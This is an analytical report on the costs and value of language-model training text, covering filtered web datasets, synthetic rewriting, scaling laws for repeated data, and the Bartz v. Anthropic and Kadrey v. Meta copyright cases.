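Strict filtering leaves less unique text than a dataset's size suggests. Li and colleagues removed duplicates from DCLM in separate portions, so copies in different portions survived, and only about 1 trillion of its 3.8 trillion tokens are unique. DCLM's processing therefore costs about 50 cents per million unique tokens, compared with 13 cents per million tokens overall. FineWeb-Edu has about 0.2 trillion unique tokens out of 1.3 trillion. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a developer would have to repeat most DCLM pages many times to train on that many.

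In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia tried to get more good text out of the same crawls. First they changed the extraction program and stopped applying the simple rules to pages that a classifier rated highly. In a test on 13 crawls, these two changes produced 57 percent more high-quality tokens. Then they combined three classifiers and gave each page the highest of its three scores. Of the pages that either DCLM's or FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated as high quality, only 10 percent got that rating from both. A single classifier put between 8 and 14 percent of the tokens in the top group, and the combination put 25 percent there. Models trained on the larger selection did at least as well on average.

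The full Nemotron-CC dataset has 4.4 trillion unique tokens from the crawl and 1.9 trillion that a model wrote. Su and colleagues compared it with older datasets by training models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, of which 73 percent came from the dataset under test.

| Dataset | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, all | 53.0 | 57.8 |
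| Nemotron-CC, best 1.1 trillion tokens | 59.0 | 60.1 |

So the full dataset matched DCLM while containing four times as many unique crawled tokens. The extra tokens should help most in long training runs, where DCLM would repeat most. Su and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, just under half of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3 on MMLU, against 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, but its average over the ten tests was only half a point higher.

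### Rewriting crawled pages

Su and colleagues produced the 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens by telling a model to restate short segments of crawled pages. Because the facts are supposed to come from the page rather than the model's own knowledge, a fairly small model is enough. They used Mistral NeMo, which has 12 billion parameters.

The rewriting instructions depended on the quality of the page. For bad pages, the aim was to remove errors and clutter while keeping the information. For good pages, the aim was to produce new wordings of the same facts, which a model can still learn from after it has seen the original several times.

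| Source text | Instruction to the model | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality, 403 billion tokens | Paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia | 336 billion |
| High quality, 451 billion tokens | Paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia | 373 billion |
| | Write varied questions with answers | 500 billion |
| | Condense into a clear passage | 158 billion |
| | Restate the useful knowledge, drop the rest | 304 billion |
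| | List the key facts | 203 billion |

Each high-quality token thus yielded 3.4 rewritten ones. Su and colleagues then trained four more 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. Replacing low-quality pages with their paraphrases raised the average score from 52.5 to 54.0. But the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1, and the researchers suspected that the rewriting model had introduced false information. They hadn't checked the rewritten text for accuracy. For high-quality pages, replacing four of the eight repetitions of the originals with rewritten versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7.

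These gains are smaller than those from the DCLM classifier, and rewriting costs more. Su and colleagues didn't publish the computing time, but their token counts allow an estimate. The model read the low-quality text once and the high-quality text five times, 2.7 trillion tokens in all, and wrote 1.9 trillion. At two operations per parameter per token:

4.5 × 10¹² tokens × 2.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token = 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

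If the chips worked as efficiently as in training, this would take about 75,000 H100-hours and cost $207,000, or 11 cents per million tokens generated. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training, because the model produces one token at a time. At a quarter of training efficiency, the cost would be 44 cents per million tokens.

The alternative to rewriting a page is often to train on the original again, with no cost for producing new text. For the 100-billion-parameter example model, rewriting raises the cost of a million training tokens from $1.14 to between $1.25 and $1.58. To justify that cost, the model has to learn 10 to 39 percent more from the rewritten text than from another repetition. The 8-billion-parameter models in the test cost about 11 cents per million tokens to train, so they would have to learn two to five times as much. Rewriting makes more financial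 sense for large models, or for a developer that will use the same text to train many models.

Even the higher estimate is a tiny fraction of the $1,600 per million tokens that Kandpal and Raffel calculated for human writing at very low wages. But the model produces this kind of cheap synthetic text by rewriting crawled pages, so it still depends on crawling.

Later work improved on these 2024 methods. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, compared its own rewritten web text with Nemotron's synthetic data. Models trained on the BeyondWeb text scored higher on average over 14 tests, by 3.1 points at 1 billion parameters, 2.0 points at 3 billion and 2.6 points at 8 billion. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it had an interest in the result, but the gain was larger than the one Su and colleagues got from rewriting, so the method of rewriting evidently matters as much as the decision to rewrite.

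Filtering has also changed since DCLM, which drops every page below a single quality cut-off and treats the rest equally. *Olmo 3* (2025), which introduces an open model, instead repeats pages more often the higher their quality score. In its experiments, this beat a flat cut-off at every level of repetition tested. It also gets more out of the best crawled pages without further collection.

### What a quality classifier selects

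In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on the web pages a classifier selects often doesn't make it better at predicting text like the classifier's good examples. They filtered a large crawl using several sets of good examples and trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on school science questions, but beyond a certain point it usually made the models worse at predicting the good examples themselves. With two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the good examples less well than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

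The reason is that a classifier learns what separates the good examples from the crawl. It ranks a page by a ratio:

how common such pages are among the good examples ÷ how common they are in the crawl

Suppose encyclopaedia articles make up 10 percent of the good examples and 5 percent of the crawl, while worked science problems make up 1 percent of the good examples and 0.1 percent of the crawl. The ratio is 2 for the articles and 10 for the problems. A strict filter keeps the problems and drops the articles, even though articles are ten times as common among the good examples. A model trained on the filtered data will be good at science questions and worse at predicting encyclopaedia articles.

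FineWeb-Edu shows a similar shift. Its classifier favoured pages about education and history over pages about business, law, entertainment and travel. The model trained on the filtered data was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, but worse at predicting Reddit posts and general web text.

This makes the estimate of a filter's value less reliable. The saving is real for a developer that wants high scores on tests like MMLU, but a developer of a travel assistant might value the rejected pages more. Most of these experiments also tested models straight after pretraining and on academic questions, which is quite different from how customers use them.

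Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether training on filtered text can beat training on the high-quality text used to build the filter. They first used a classifier to select the top 20 percent of a crawl as their high-quality set. They then trained a second classifier on that set and used it to select the top 1 percent of the crawl. A model trained on the 1 percent answered 53.8 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 50.1 percent for a model trained on the high-quality set. They concluded that filtering can be a better investment than collecting more high-quality text. The experiment only partly supports that conclusion, because the high-quality set was itself a fifth of a web crawl and the result may not apply to text from a publisher or a hired expert.

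### Scraped text and curated text

A developer that switches from a raw crawl to DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb-Edu or Nemotron-CC still depends on scraping, and needs more of it per training token because strict filters discard so much of the crawl.

The more useful comparison is between filtered web pages and text from sources that people already consider good. In tests with 1.4-billion-parameter models, Li and colleagues replaced a third of the crawled text with a mixture of Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, computer code and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. This raised the CORE score by 2.2 points when the crawled text was C4 and by 1.4 when it was RefinedWeb, but lowered it by 1.2 when it was DCLM-Baseline. Good filtering had removed the advantage of the selected sources, at least on general tests. For specialised skills, Li and colleagues still added separate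 collections of code and mathematics when they trained their largest model.

High-quality text can also be valuable even when it makes up little of the training data. The DCLM classifier selected 3.8 trillion tokens using only 200,000 good examples. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using small high-quality collections mainly to guide filters, because they are too narrow to train a model on. A developer that pays for a few hundred thousand excellent documents may therefore gain most by using them to filter a crawl, and the purchase is worth more when the crawl is larger.

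## The 2026 experiments on discarded and repeated text

A developer that wants to train on 10 trillion tokens will run short of strictly filtered text, since DCLM-Baseline has only about 1 trillion unique tokens. The developer can train on the good text for ten epochs, which adds no collection cost, but the model learns less from each pass. Alternatively, it can loosen the filter to get new text of lower quality from pages it would otherwise have thrown away. If repetition works well, a developer needs less of the web, but if models can learn from rejected pages, those pages have some value.

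### The four-epoch rule

Most early large language models were trained on each page about once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of repetition by training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens four times, and another of the same size on 178 billion different tokens once. The first model's loss was only 0.5 percent higher. Based on this result, many developers adopted the rule of thumb that training on the same text for four epochs is nearly as good as training on fresh text.

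Muennighoff and colleagues also fitted a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would teach a model as much as the repeated text does:

effective data = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and 15 is a constant estimated from the experiments. The first few repeats count almost as much as new text. As R grows, the bracket approaches 16, so no amount of repetition can make a dataset worth more than 16 times its size.

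The formula gives the price below which fresh text is a better deal than repeated text. Training the 100-billion-parameter example model for another epoch costs $1.14 of compute per million tokens. Text repeated in the sixteenth epoch is worth 38 percent as much as fresh text, so matching a million fresh tokens with repeated ones costs $3.00. Training on fresh text also costs $1.14 per million tokens, which leaves up to $1.86 to spend on getting it.

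| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of unique data | Value of the last epoch | Most worth paying for a million fresh tokens instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 97% | $0.04 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% | $0.21 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 65% | $0.62 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% | $1.86 |
| 32 | 14.1 | 13% | $7.57 |

*Calculated from the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. Assumes that the fresh text is as good as the repeated text and that the developer uses it once.*

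DCLM's processing costs about 50 cents per million unique tokens. At that price, getting more text of the same quality would be worthwhile before training on the existing text for an eighth epoch, but not before a fourth. Licensing text at $10 per million tokens would be worthwhile only after about 35 epochs, unless the licensed text is better or the developer repeats it too.

The formula underestimates the harm from heavy repetition. In some runs, including one with 44 epochs, the loss began to rise partway through training, and the formula can't represent a model getting worse.

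The best filter also depends on how long a developer trains. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed this with models that match images to captions. It compared training on 128 million image-caption pairs from the web with training on only the best 10 percent. The filtered pairs gave better results in short runs, but the unfiltered pairs did better after the models had seen about 450 million examples. By then, a model training on the filtered set had seen each pair about 35 times and had little left to learn from it. Language models usually repeat their training data far fewer times, so the experiment left open whether unfiltered text could ever give better results.

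### Training on the whole crawl

In 2026, Mohri and colleagues tested this on text by asking which dataset produces the best model with unlimited compute. For each dataset, they tried larger models and longer training until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of compute. This isn't feasible with all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters.

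They compared the smallest sample with five filtered versions of it. They filtered three versions with one simple rule each (language, repetition or common words), the fourth with all the RefinedWeb-style rules, and the fifth with the complete DCLM pipeline, which left only 14 million tokens.

The researchers scored each model by its average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written texts. All three are much cleaner than a raw crawl, so this choice should have favoured the filters.

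The 15-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text never caught up with those trained on text from the four looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 epochs. Models with 330 million parameters or more did worse at first when trained on unfiltered text, but eventually did better than when trained on any of the five filtered versions. Larger models needed less training before unfiltered text gave better results. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text had the lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37. Scores on three sets of easy test questions were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

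This is consistent with the DCLM experiments. With little compute, unfiltered text was the worst choice in this comparison too. It became the best choice only after the models had learned most of what they could from the filtered text.

Because 14 million tokens is very little for a model with a billion parameters, Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM text, and unfiltered text still gave better results. But the amount of text matters as well as the share that a filter keeps, and a developer needs a huge amount of compute to exhaust the full DCLM-Baseline.

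The experiments with larger samples show how quickly that requirement grows. For these, the researchers compared unfiltered text only with the RefinedWeb-style rules.

| Size of unfiltered sample | Epochs before it wins | Tokens processed | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 | 0.7 billion | $8 |
| 2 billion tokens | about 3 | 6 billion | $70 |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 | 100 billion | $1,140 |

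*For a model with 1 billion parameters. Costs use the same chip speed and rent as the example model.*

A sample 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much training before the discarded text helped. A larger model needs fewer epochs to reach that point, but each epoch takes more compute. A model that is too small may never reach it. One with 80 million parameters did better with unfiltered text on the smallest sample but not on the largest.

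### Why junk does so little harm

Mohri and colleagues then added junk to the sample. In one test, they invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and strung them together into documents. Small models trained with this text did worse than those trained without it, but the gap shrank as model size increased.

In the other test, the researchers added real web pages with the words in random order to the training data. At 330 million parameters, models given up to four times as much scrambled text as normal text eventually did better than a model trained on the normal text alone. The model given eight times as much hadn't caught up after 100 billion tokens, but its loss was still falling.

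Scrambled pages can help because related words, such as "France" and "Paris", still appear in the same document even when the sentence around them is gone. A large model also seems able to learn the patterns of junk without losing the patterns of normal text. The researchers proved a version of this for a much simpler kind of model, which can fit several separate tasks perfectly if it has enough capacity but loses accuracy on some of them if it has too little.

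Training on scrambled text had one drawback, though it affects few uses of a language model. The model lost its advantage when predicting the first word of a document, because there is no earlier text to indicate whether the document is scrambled.

False statements are more dangerous than gibberish. If the training data often includes "The capital of France is Copenhagen", a model will learn the wrong capital, however large it is. To estimate how common such errors are, the researchers took questions from four subjects in MMLU, searched the crawl for pages with matching keywords, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to classify each page as supporting or contradicting the correct answer.

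| Subject | Supporting pages per question | Contradicting pages per question |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1. That is reassuring about textbook facts, but it is little evidence about health advice, politics or product claims, where people have more reason to publish falsehoods.

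A filter makes a model more accurate on a question only if it keeps a larger share of the correct pages than of the wrong ones. Suppose 90 of 100 relevant pages are correct. A filter that keeps half of the correct pages and a tenth of the wrong ones leaves 45 correct and 1 wrong, so 98 percent are correct. If it instead keeps a tenth of the correct pages and a fifth of the wrong ones, it leaves 9 correct and 2 wrong, and the correct share falls from 90 percent to 82 percent. A strict filter that selects for style could lower the share in this way, since a page that confidently states something false can be as well written as a correct one.

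### How much compute the discarded text needs

Mohri and colleagues extended the trend in their crossing points and estimated that training on all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool would beat filtering them with the RefinedWeb-style rules at about 10³⁰ FLOP. They got similar estimates whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four epochs.

However, the two versions imply very different models. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on the whole pool about 40 times. With four epochs, it is enough to train one with about 170 trillion parameters.

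They put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In mid-2026, Epoch AI gave the same figure for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run. Larger runs may have gone unreported since, because developers rarely publish their compute. The estimated crossing point, 10³⁰ FLOP, is 2,000 times higher. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models grows about fivefold a year. If that continued from Grok 4's release in 2025, a run would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in about 2030. Mohri and colleagues cite a slower forecast, in which runs reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

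Cost is a bigger obstacle than the date suggests. At the speed and rental price assumed for the example model, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost $1.9 trillion, compared with about $950 million for 5 × 10²⁶. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's cost estimates, puts the most expensive run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if compute became ten times cheaper, the larger run would cost $190 billion.

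The estimate is also very uncertain. The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the biggest sample in the experiments, so a small error in the trend would become a large one. Unlike many of the largest models, the models in the experiments were all dense, which means they used every parameter on every token. None of them went through post-training, which might hide or magnify the effects of bad text. The samples also contained fewer duplicates than the full crawl, and they came from before 2023, when the web had little machine-written text. A crawl from 2026 has more, and nobody has shown that models tolerate it as well as they tolerate scrambled words.

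Today, discarded text is worth very little to developers for training. It is still worth keeping, because storing DCLM-Pool for a year costs less than $100,000 and a developer that deletes its rejected pages may not be able to collect them again.

### Mixing scarce text with ordinary text

Developers often add a scarce source, such as text in a smaller language or a set of mathematics pages, to a large amount of ordinary web text. They rarely train on one small collection over and over. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied such mixtures at Apple in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, using more than 2,000 training runs and models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. The scarce sources included German, French and Swahili text, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

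In these mixtures, the best results often came from using the scarce text 15 to 20 times, well beyond the four-epoch rule. Because the ordinary text kept supplying new material, the model took longer to start memorising the scarce text instead of learning from it.

Their formula for effective data takes the one from Muennighoff and colleagues and adds the ordinary text:

effective data = (1 − h) × D + τ × T × [1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

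D is the total number of training tokens, h is the share of them that comes from the scarce source, and T is the number of unique scarce tokens. Each scarce token appears r = h × D ÷ T times in training. The constant r₁ sets how fast repeats lose value, and τ is the value of a scarce token relative to an ordinary one.

Take a training run of 100 billion tokens, a fifth of them from a scarce source with 1 billion unique tokens, so r is 20. Sedova and colleagues don't give a single value for r₁, so this example uses the earlier value of 15 and sets τ to 1:

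80 billion + 1 billion × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−19/15))] = 80 billion + 11.8 billion = 91.8 billion

Training on the mixture is equivalent to training on 91.8 billion fresh tokens. Training on the scarce source alone 100 times would take the same compute but be equivalent to only 16 billion.

The formula gives only a rough estimate of the best share of scarce text. When the researchers used it to choose that share, the median choice wasted 26 percent of the training tokens compared with the best share they found by trial. The formula was least accurate for mixtures of high- and low-quality text.

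Those mixtures come closest to testing the choice between repeating good pages and accepting worse ones. Using DCLM's classifier, the researchers separated the top 1 percent of pages from the next 9 percent and mixed each group with ordinary DCLM text. After 30 billion training tokens, the best model using the next 9 percent did better, with a loss of 2.33 compared with 2.80 for the best model using the top 1 percent. The researchers measured loss on the classifier's own examples of good text, which should have favored the top 1 percent.

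But the comparison put the top 1 percent at a disadvantage because it had only 26 million tokens. The smallest share the researchers tried was a tenth of the mixture, so by the end of training the models had trained on those pages at least 115 times. The result shows that repeating pages more than a hundred times is worse than using a looser filter, but not that repeating them twenty times is.

Further tests support that reading. The researchers gave each quality group ten times as much text, which reduced the repetition. A stricter group, the pages between the top 1 and top 5 percent, then stayed ahead of the broader 9 percent throughout training. When they cut the groups to equal size, the stricter filter always gave better results. Loosening a filter therefore helps only once repetition has started to make the good text less useful, which happens later for a developer with a larger crawl.

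### When repetition fails

The figure of 15 to 20 repeats applies to sources that are small relative to the training run. In tests with Wikipedia and scientific papers, Sedova and colleagues found that the best number of repeats was around 30 for the smallest collections and below 7 for the largest.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found lower limits on useful repetition by comparing repeated text with fresh text in models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A second epoch was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as fresh text. The average value of the repeats fell to half that of fresh text after four or five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Under the older formula, repeats would still be worth 88 percent as much as fresh text after five epochs. The difference may be partly because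 Chai and Xiong didn't use weight decay, a common technique that limits the damage from repetition.

In about a quarter of the runs where the comparison was possible, repeating text produced a worse model than stopping after one epoch. Nearly all of these runs combined many epochs with little unique text per parameter.

When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique text in proportion to model size, the best number stayed close to 4. A developer that builds a larger model therefore can't just repeat its old collection more times and has to find more text.

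The order of the repeats also matters. Training on the whole collection before repeating any of it worked far better than repeating each part several times in a row, which raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte of text. Shuffling the order within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte.

Repeated text loses its training value faster in some subjects than in others. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) mixed web text with one specialised source at a time and repeated that source one to seven times.

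| Source | Best number of uses |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 to 6 |
| Computer code | 4 to 5 |
| Wikipedia | 3 to 4 |
| Medical text | 3 to 4 |

The experiments also tested whether repeated text can replace new text from the same source. Training four times on a quarter of the mathematics text gave only slightly worse results than training once on all of it. With Wikipedia, results got much worse when text was used more than twice. One plausible reason is that the same mathematical method appears in many problems, while an encyclopaedia article may contain facts found nowhere else in the collection, so repeating other articles can't replace it.

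Studies disagree on how well code tolerates repetition. Li, Gu and colleagues found that sources with more predictable text, including code, tolerate more repetition. Chai and Xiong found that training for 12 epochs on code was clearly worse than training for one, while 12 epochs on ordinary web text were still better than one. Chai and Xiong trained on code alone, whereas Li, Gu and colleagues mixed it with fresh web text, which may have protected their models. Neither team tested that explanation.

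A developer can also combine the two options by repeating its best pages and adding slightly worse ones. Liu and colleagues at ByteDance trained two models with 850 million parameters, showing one the top 5 percent of pages about 16 times and the other about 10 times. The two models did equally well at first, but the one with more repetition finished with a higher loss. The researchers then used these results to predict the best mixture for a model with 2.5 billion parameters. The predicted mixture used the top 5 percent of pages about ten times, the next 15 percent about three times, and almost nothing from the rest. It beat the four others they tried, so at this scale it was still best to discard most of the crawl and repeat what remained.

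Repetition also spreads the price of a licence over more training. If a licence costs $10 per million tokens, training the example model on the text once costs $11.14 per million effective tokens. By the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, four epochs reduce the cost to $3.91 and twenty reduce it to $2.79. Most of the saving comes from the first four epochs, so it hardly depends on whether the more optimistic limits on repetition hold for large models.

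## Anthropic's books: purchase, piracy and the price of legal risk

Legal risk is the hardest part of the cost of training text to estimate, because few developers have had to pay for it. Anthropic is an exception. It downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, later bought and scanned millions of printed ones, and then agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the downloads. Both methods provided the same kind of text, so their costs can be compared directly.

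### How Anthropic got its books

The facts come from a ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors. William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued the ruling on 23 June 2025.

In early 2021, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of about 197,000 pirated books. The company then downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen) in 2021 and at least two million from Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) in 2022. It trained models on selections from these books and kept the rest in case they became useful. If each book has 70,000 words, or about 93,000 tokens, seven million copies contain about 650 billion tokens. That is about two thirds of the amount of unique text in DCLM-Baseline, though the book collection also contained duplicates.

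In 2024, Anthropic hired a former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project to get more books with less legal trouble. He asked publishers about licences but soon let the talks lapse. Instead, Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned each book into a file of page images with machine-readable text, and threw the paper away.

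### What the judge allowed

Anthropic argued that its copying was fair use. Under US law, judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. The first factor favours copying that is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose and doesn't just replace the original.

Alsup applied these factors separately to each thing Anthropic had done.

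| What Anthropic did | Fair use? | Alsup's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Claude on books | Yes | Training was highly transformative, and the authors didn't allege that Claude gave users copies of their books |
| Scanned printed books it had bought | Yes | Each scan replaced a paper copy, and Anthropic didn't share it outside the company |
| Kept a library of pirated books | No | Anthropic could have bought the books, and a plan to train on some of them didn't excuse building the library |

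So Anthropic's mistake was pirating the books, not training on them. Alsup added that buying a book later didn't cancel the liability for pirating it, although it might reduce the damages.

### What piracy cost

In July 2025, Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of everyone whose books met certain conditions, and Anthropic settled before trial. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. She overruled all 53 objections, according to Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026). The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed 91 percent of them, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books used to train* (2026).

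The settlement costs Anthropic $1.5 billion, of which more than $101 million goes to the rights holders' lawyers, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic is to pay in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, according to the AI Law Wiki. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed against the approval, so the case isn't quite over.

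The price per token is:

$3,000 ÷ 0.093 million tokens = about $32,000 per million tokens

This is twenty times what Kandpal and Raffel estimate it would cost to pay people very low wages to write the same number of words. The money also doesn't buy Anthropic any text. Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files, according to 650 KENI's *Court Approves Record $1.5B Copyright Settlement* (2026), so it would have to get the books again to keep training on them.

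Buying the books in the first place would have been far cheaper. Suppose a second-hand copy costs $5 in bulk, a new one costs $20, and cutting, scanning and text recognition cost another $5 per book.

| Route | Per book | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Second-hand copy, scanned | $10 | $107 |
| New copy, scanned | $25 | $268 |
| Settlement, spread over all seven million downloads | $214 | $2,300 |
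| Settlement, per book covered | $3,000 | $32,000 |

*The purchase and scanning prices are assumptions. The ruling says only that Anthropic spent "many millions" on millions of books.*

At $10 each, seven million books would have cost $70 million, about a twentieth of the settlement. This comparison makes buying look slightly better than it was, because some of the pirated titles are out of print or expensive, and downloading a library takes much less time than shipping and scanning one. Saving time may have mattered more than saving money to a new company trying to catch up with OpenAI in 2021.

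Even lawfully bought books are expensive next to web pages. Buying and scanning them costs $107 per million tokens, over 90 times as much as training the 100-billion-parameter example model on that text once. But Anthropic can reuse its scans for every later model. If it trains ten models on them for four epochs each, the cost falls to about $2.70 per million tokens of training.

There is little public evidence on whether books are worth even that. Adding books and other selected sources to a well-filtered crawl didn't help in the DCLM experiments, but those tests mostly used short questions, so they wouldn't show whether books make a model better at writing or at following a long argument. According to Alsup's ruling, Anthropic wanted books for their good writing.

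### How the probability of paying changes the decision

A developer choosing between piracy and purchase doesn't know whether anyone will sue successfully, so it has to weigh the purchase price against its expected liability. With a payment of $3,000 per book, the figures are:

| Chance of having to pay | Expected liability per book | Per million tokens | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $3 | $32 | piracy |
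| 0.33% | $10 | $107 | equal |
| 1% | $30 | $321 | purchase |
| 5% | $150 | $1,600 | purchase |
| 20% | $600 | $6,400 | purchase |

*Compared with $10 for a second-hand copy and a scan. Assumes that the pirated copy is free.*

For a book whose owner can claim, piracy is cheaper than buying only if the chance of having to pay is below one in 300, or about 0.3 percent. But Anthropic paid for only about 7 percent of the copies it had downloaded, because many were duplicates or didn't qualify for the class. Averaged over the whole library, the payment was $214 per copy, which raises the threshold to 4.7 percent. In 2021, no developer had paid anything for training data obtained this way, so a manager could have believed the chance was lower than that.

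The size of the payment was also uncertain. US law lets the owner of a registered work ask for statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of financial loss. The court normally sets them between $750 and $30,000 per work, but can go up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For 482,000 books, the lowest award would have been about $360 million and the highest about $72 billion. Anthropic's settlement was much nearer the bottom of that range, but an award at trial could have put the company out of business.

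Expected liability doesn't show whether a company could survive the loss. A 2 percent chance of losing $72 billion has the same expected cost as a certain bill of $1.44 billion, but the company could survive only the smaller loss. A small developer should therefore pay more than the expected cost to avoid a lawsuit. Ruin is less of a threat to a large developer. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent the equivalent of the whole settlement on compute and infrastructure about every two weeks.

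### Why web pages carry a different risk

Few web pages could lead to a claim like the one in *Bartz*, mainly because hardly anyone registers a blog post or a forum comment with the US Copyright Office, while publishers routinely register books. The owner of an American work has to register it before suing. To get statutory damages, the owner must usually have registered it before the copying began, or within three months of publication. Otherwise, the owner can claim only actual losses and the copier's profits from the work, which might be less than a cent for a single page.

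A class of web page owners would also be harder to form. Alsup's class covered books with a standard identification number and a timely copyright registration, which let lawyers match the pirate sites' catalogues with official records. The web has no such catalogue, so lawyers would have to find the owners, many of them anonymous, of billions of pages and work out which ones had given permission.

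Legal risk also depends on how a scraper gets the text. Owners of ordinary web pages put them online for anyone to read, whereas LibGen had no right to distribute its books. A scraper that breaks through a paywall loses much of this advantage. US law provides separate damages of $200 to $2,500 for each time someone bypasses a technical lock on a copyrighted work, and courts have generally not required copyright registration for those claims.

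Registered news sites are the exception. Courts award statutory damages per work, regardless of length, so copying short works risks the highest damages per token. The minimum award for a million tokens of books, or about 11 books, is $8,000. For a million tokens of news, or about 830 articles of 1,200 tokens each, it would be $625,000 if each article counted as a separate registered work. A publisher that registers a whole issue or website as a single compilation may get only one award, but courts differ on when that limit applies.

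The same odds can therefore produce very different costs. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance of having to pay the minimum for every registered page in its dataset. If one page in 10,000 is registered, the risk adds about 63 cents per million tokens. If the dataset consists entirely of separately registered articles, it adds $6,250. Most of the legal risk in a crawl comes from a small group of publishers, and the robots.txt experiments suggest that a developer can leave them out with little loss, except in specialised fields.

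A payment the size of Anthropic's settlement, spread over 10 trillion tokens of web text, comes to $150 per million tokens. Even a 1 percent chance of such a payment adds an expected cost of $1.50 per million tokens, more than the compute cost of training the example model on them once.

### Market harm and *Kadrey v. Meta*

The probability of paying depends on whether other courts agree with Alsup. As Silicon Canals points out, the settlement left his fair-use ruling intact, but the ruling doesn't bind judges in other cases. Anthropic presents the ruling as a landmark, and its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, told the Associated Press that it showed "that training AI on books is fair use under copyright law".

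Two days after that ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge on the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate sites. Meta won on the training claim, but Chhabria wrote that developers would need permission in many other cases.

The disagreement was about the fourth factor, the effect on the market. Chhabria considered several ways in which training might hurt authors:

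- **Copying.** A model might give readers the book itself. The evidence showed that Llama wouldn't produce more than about 50 words of any of the authors' books, so Chhabria rejected this claim.
- **Lost licence fees.** Authors might have sold Meta the right to train on their books. He rejected this claim as circular, because an author is entitled to the fee only if training without permission is illegal in the first place.
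- **Dilution.** A model might help people produce so many competing books that the originals sell less. Chhabria thought this argument could often win, but the authors had offered almost no evidence for it.

Alsup had dismissed the dilution argument by comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would create too many competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model lets one person quickly produce an enormous number of texts.

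The judges also treated piracy differently. Alsup saw building a pirated library as a separate use that needed its own justification. Chhabria judged the downloads mainly by their purpose, which was training. He left open a claim that Meta had distributed books while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

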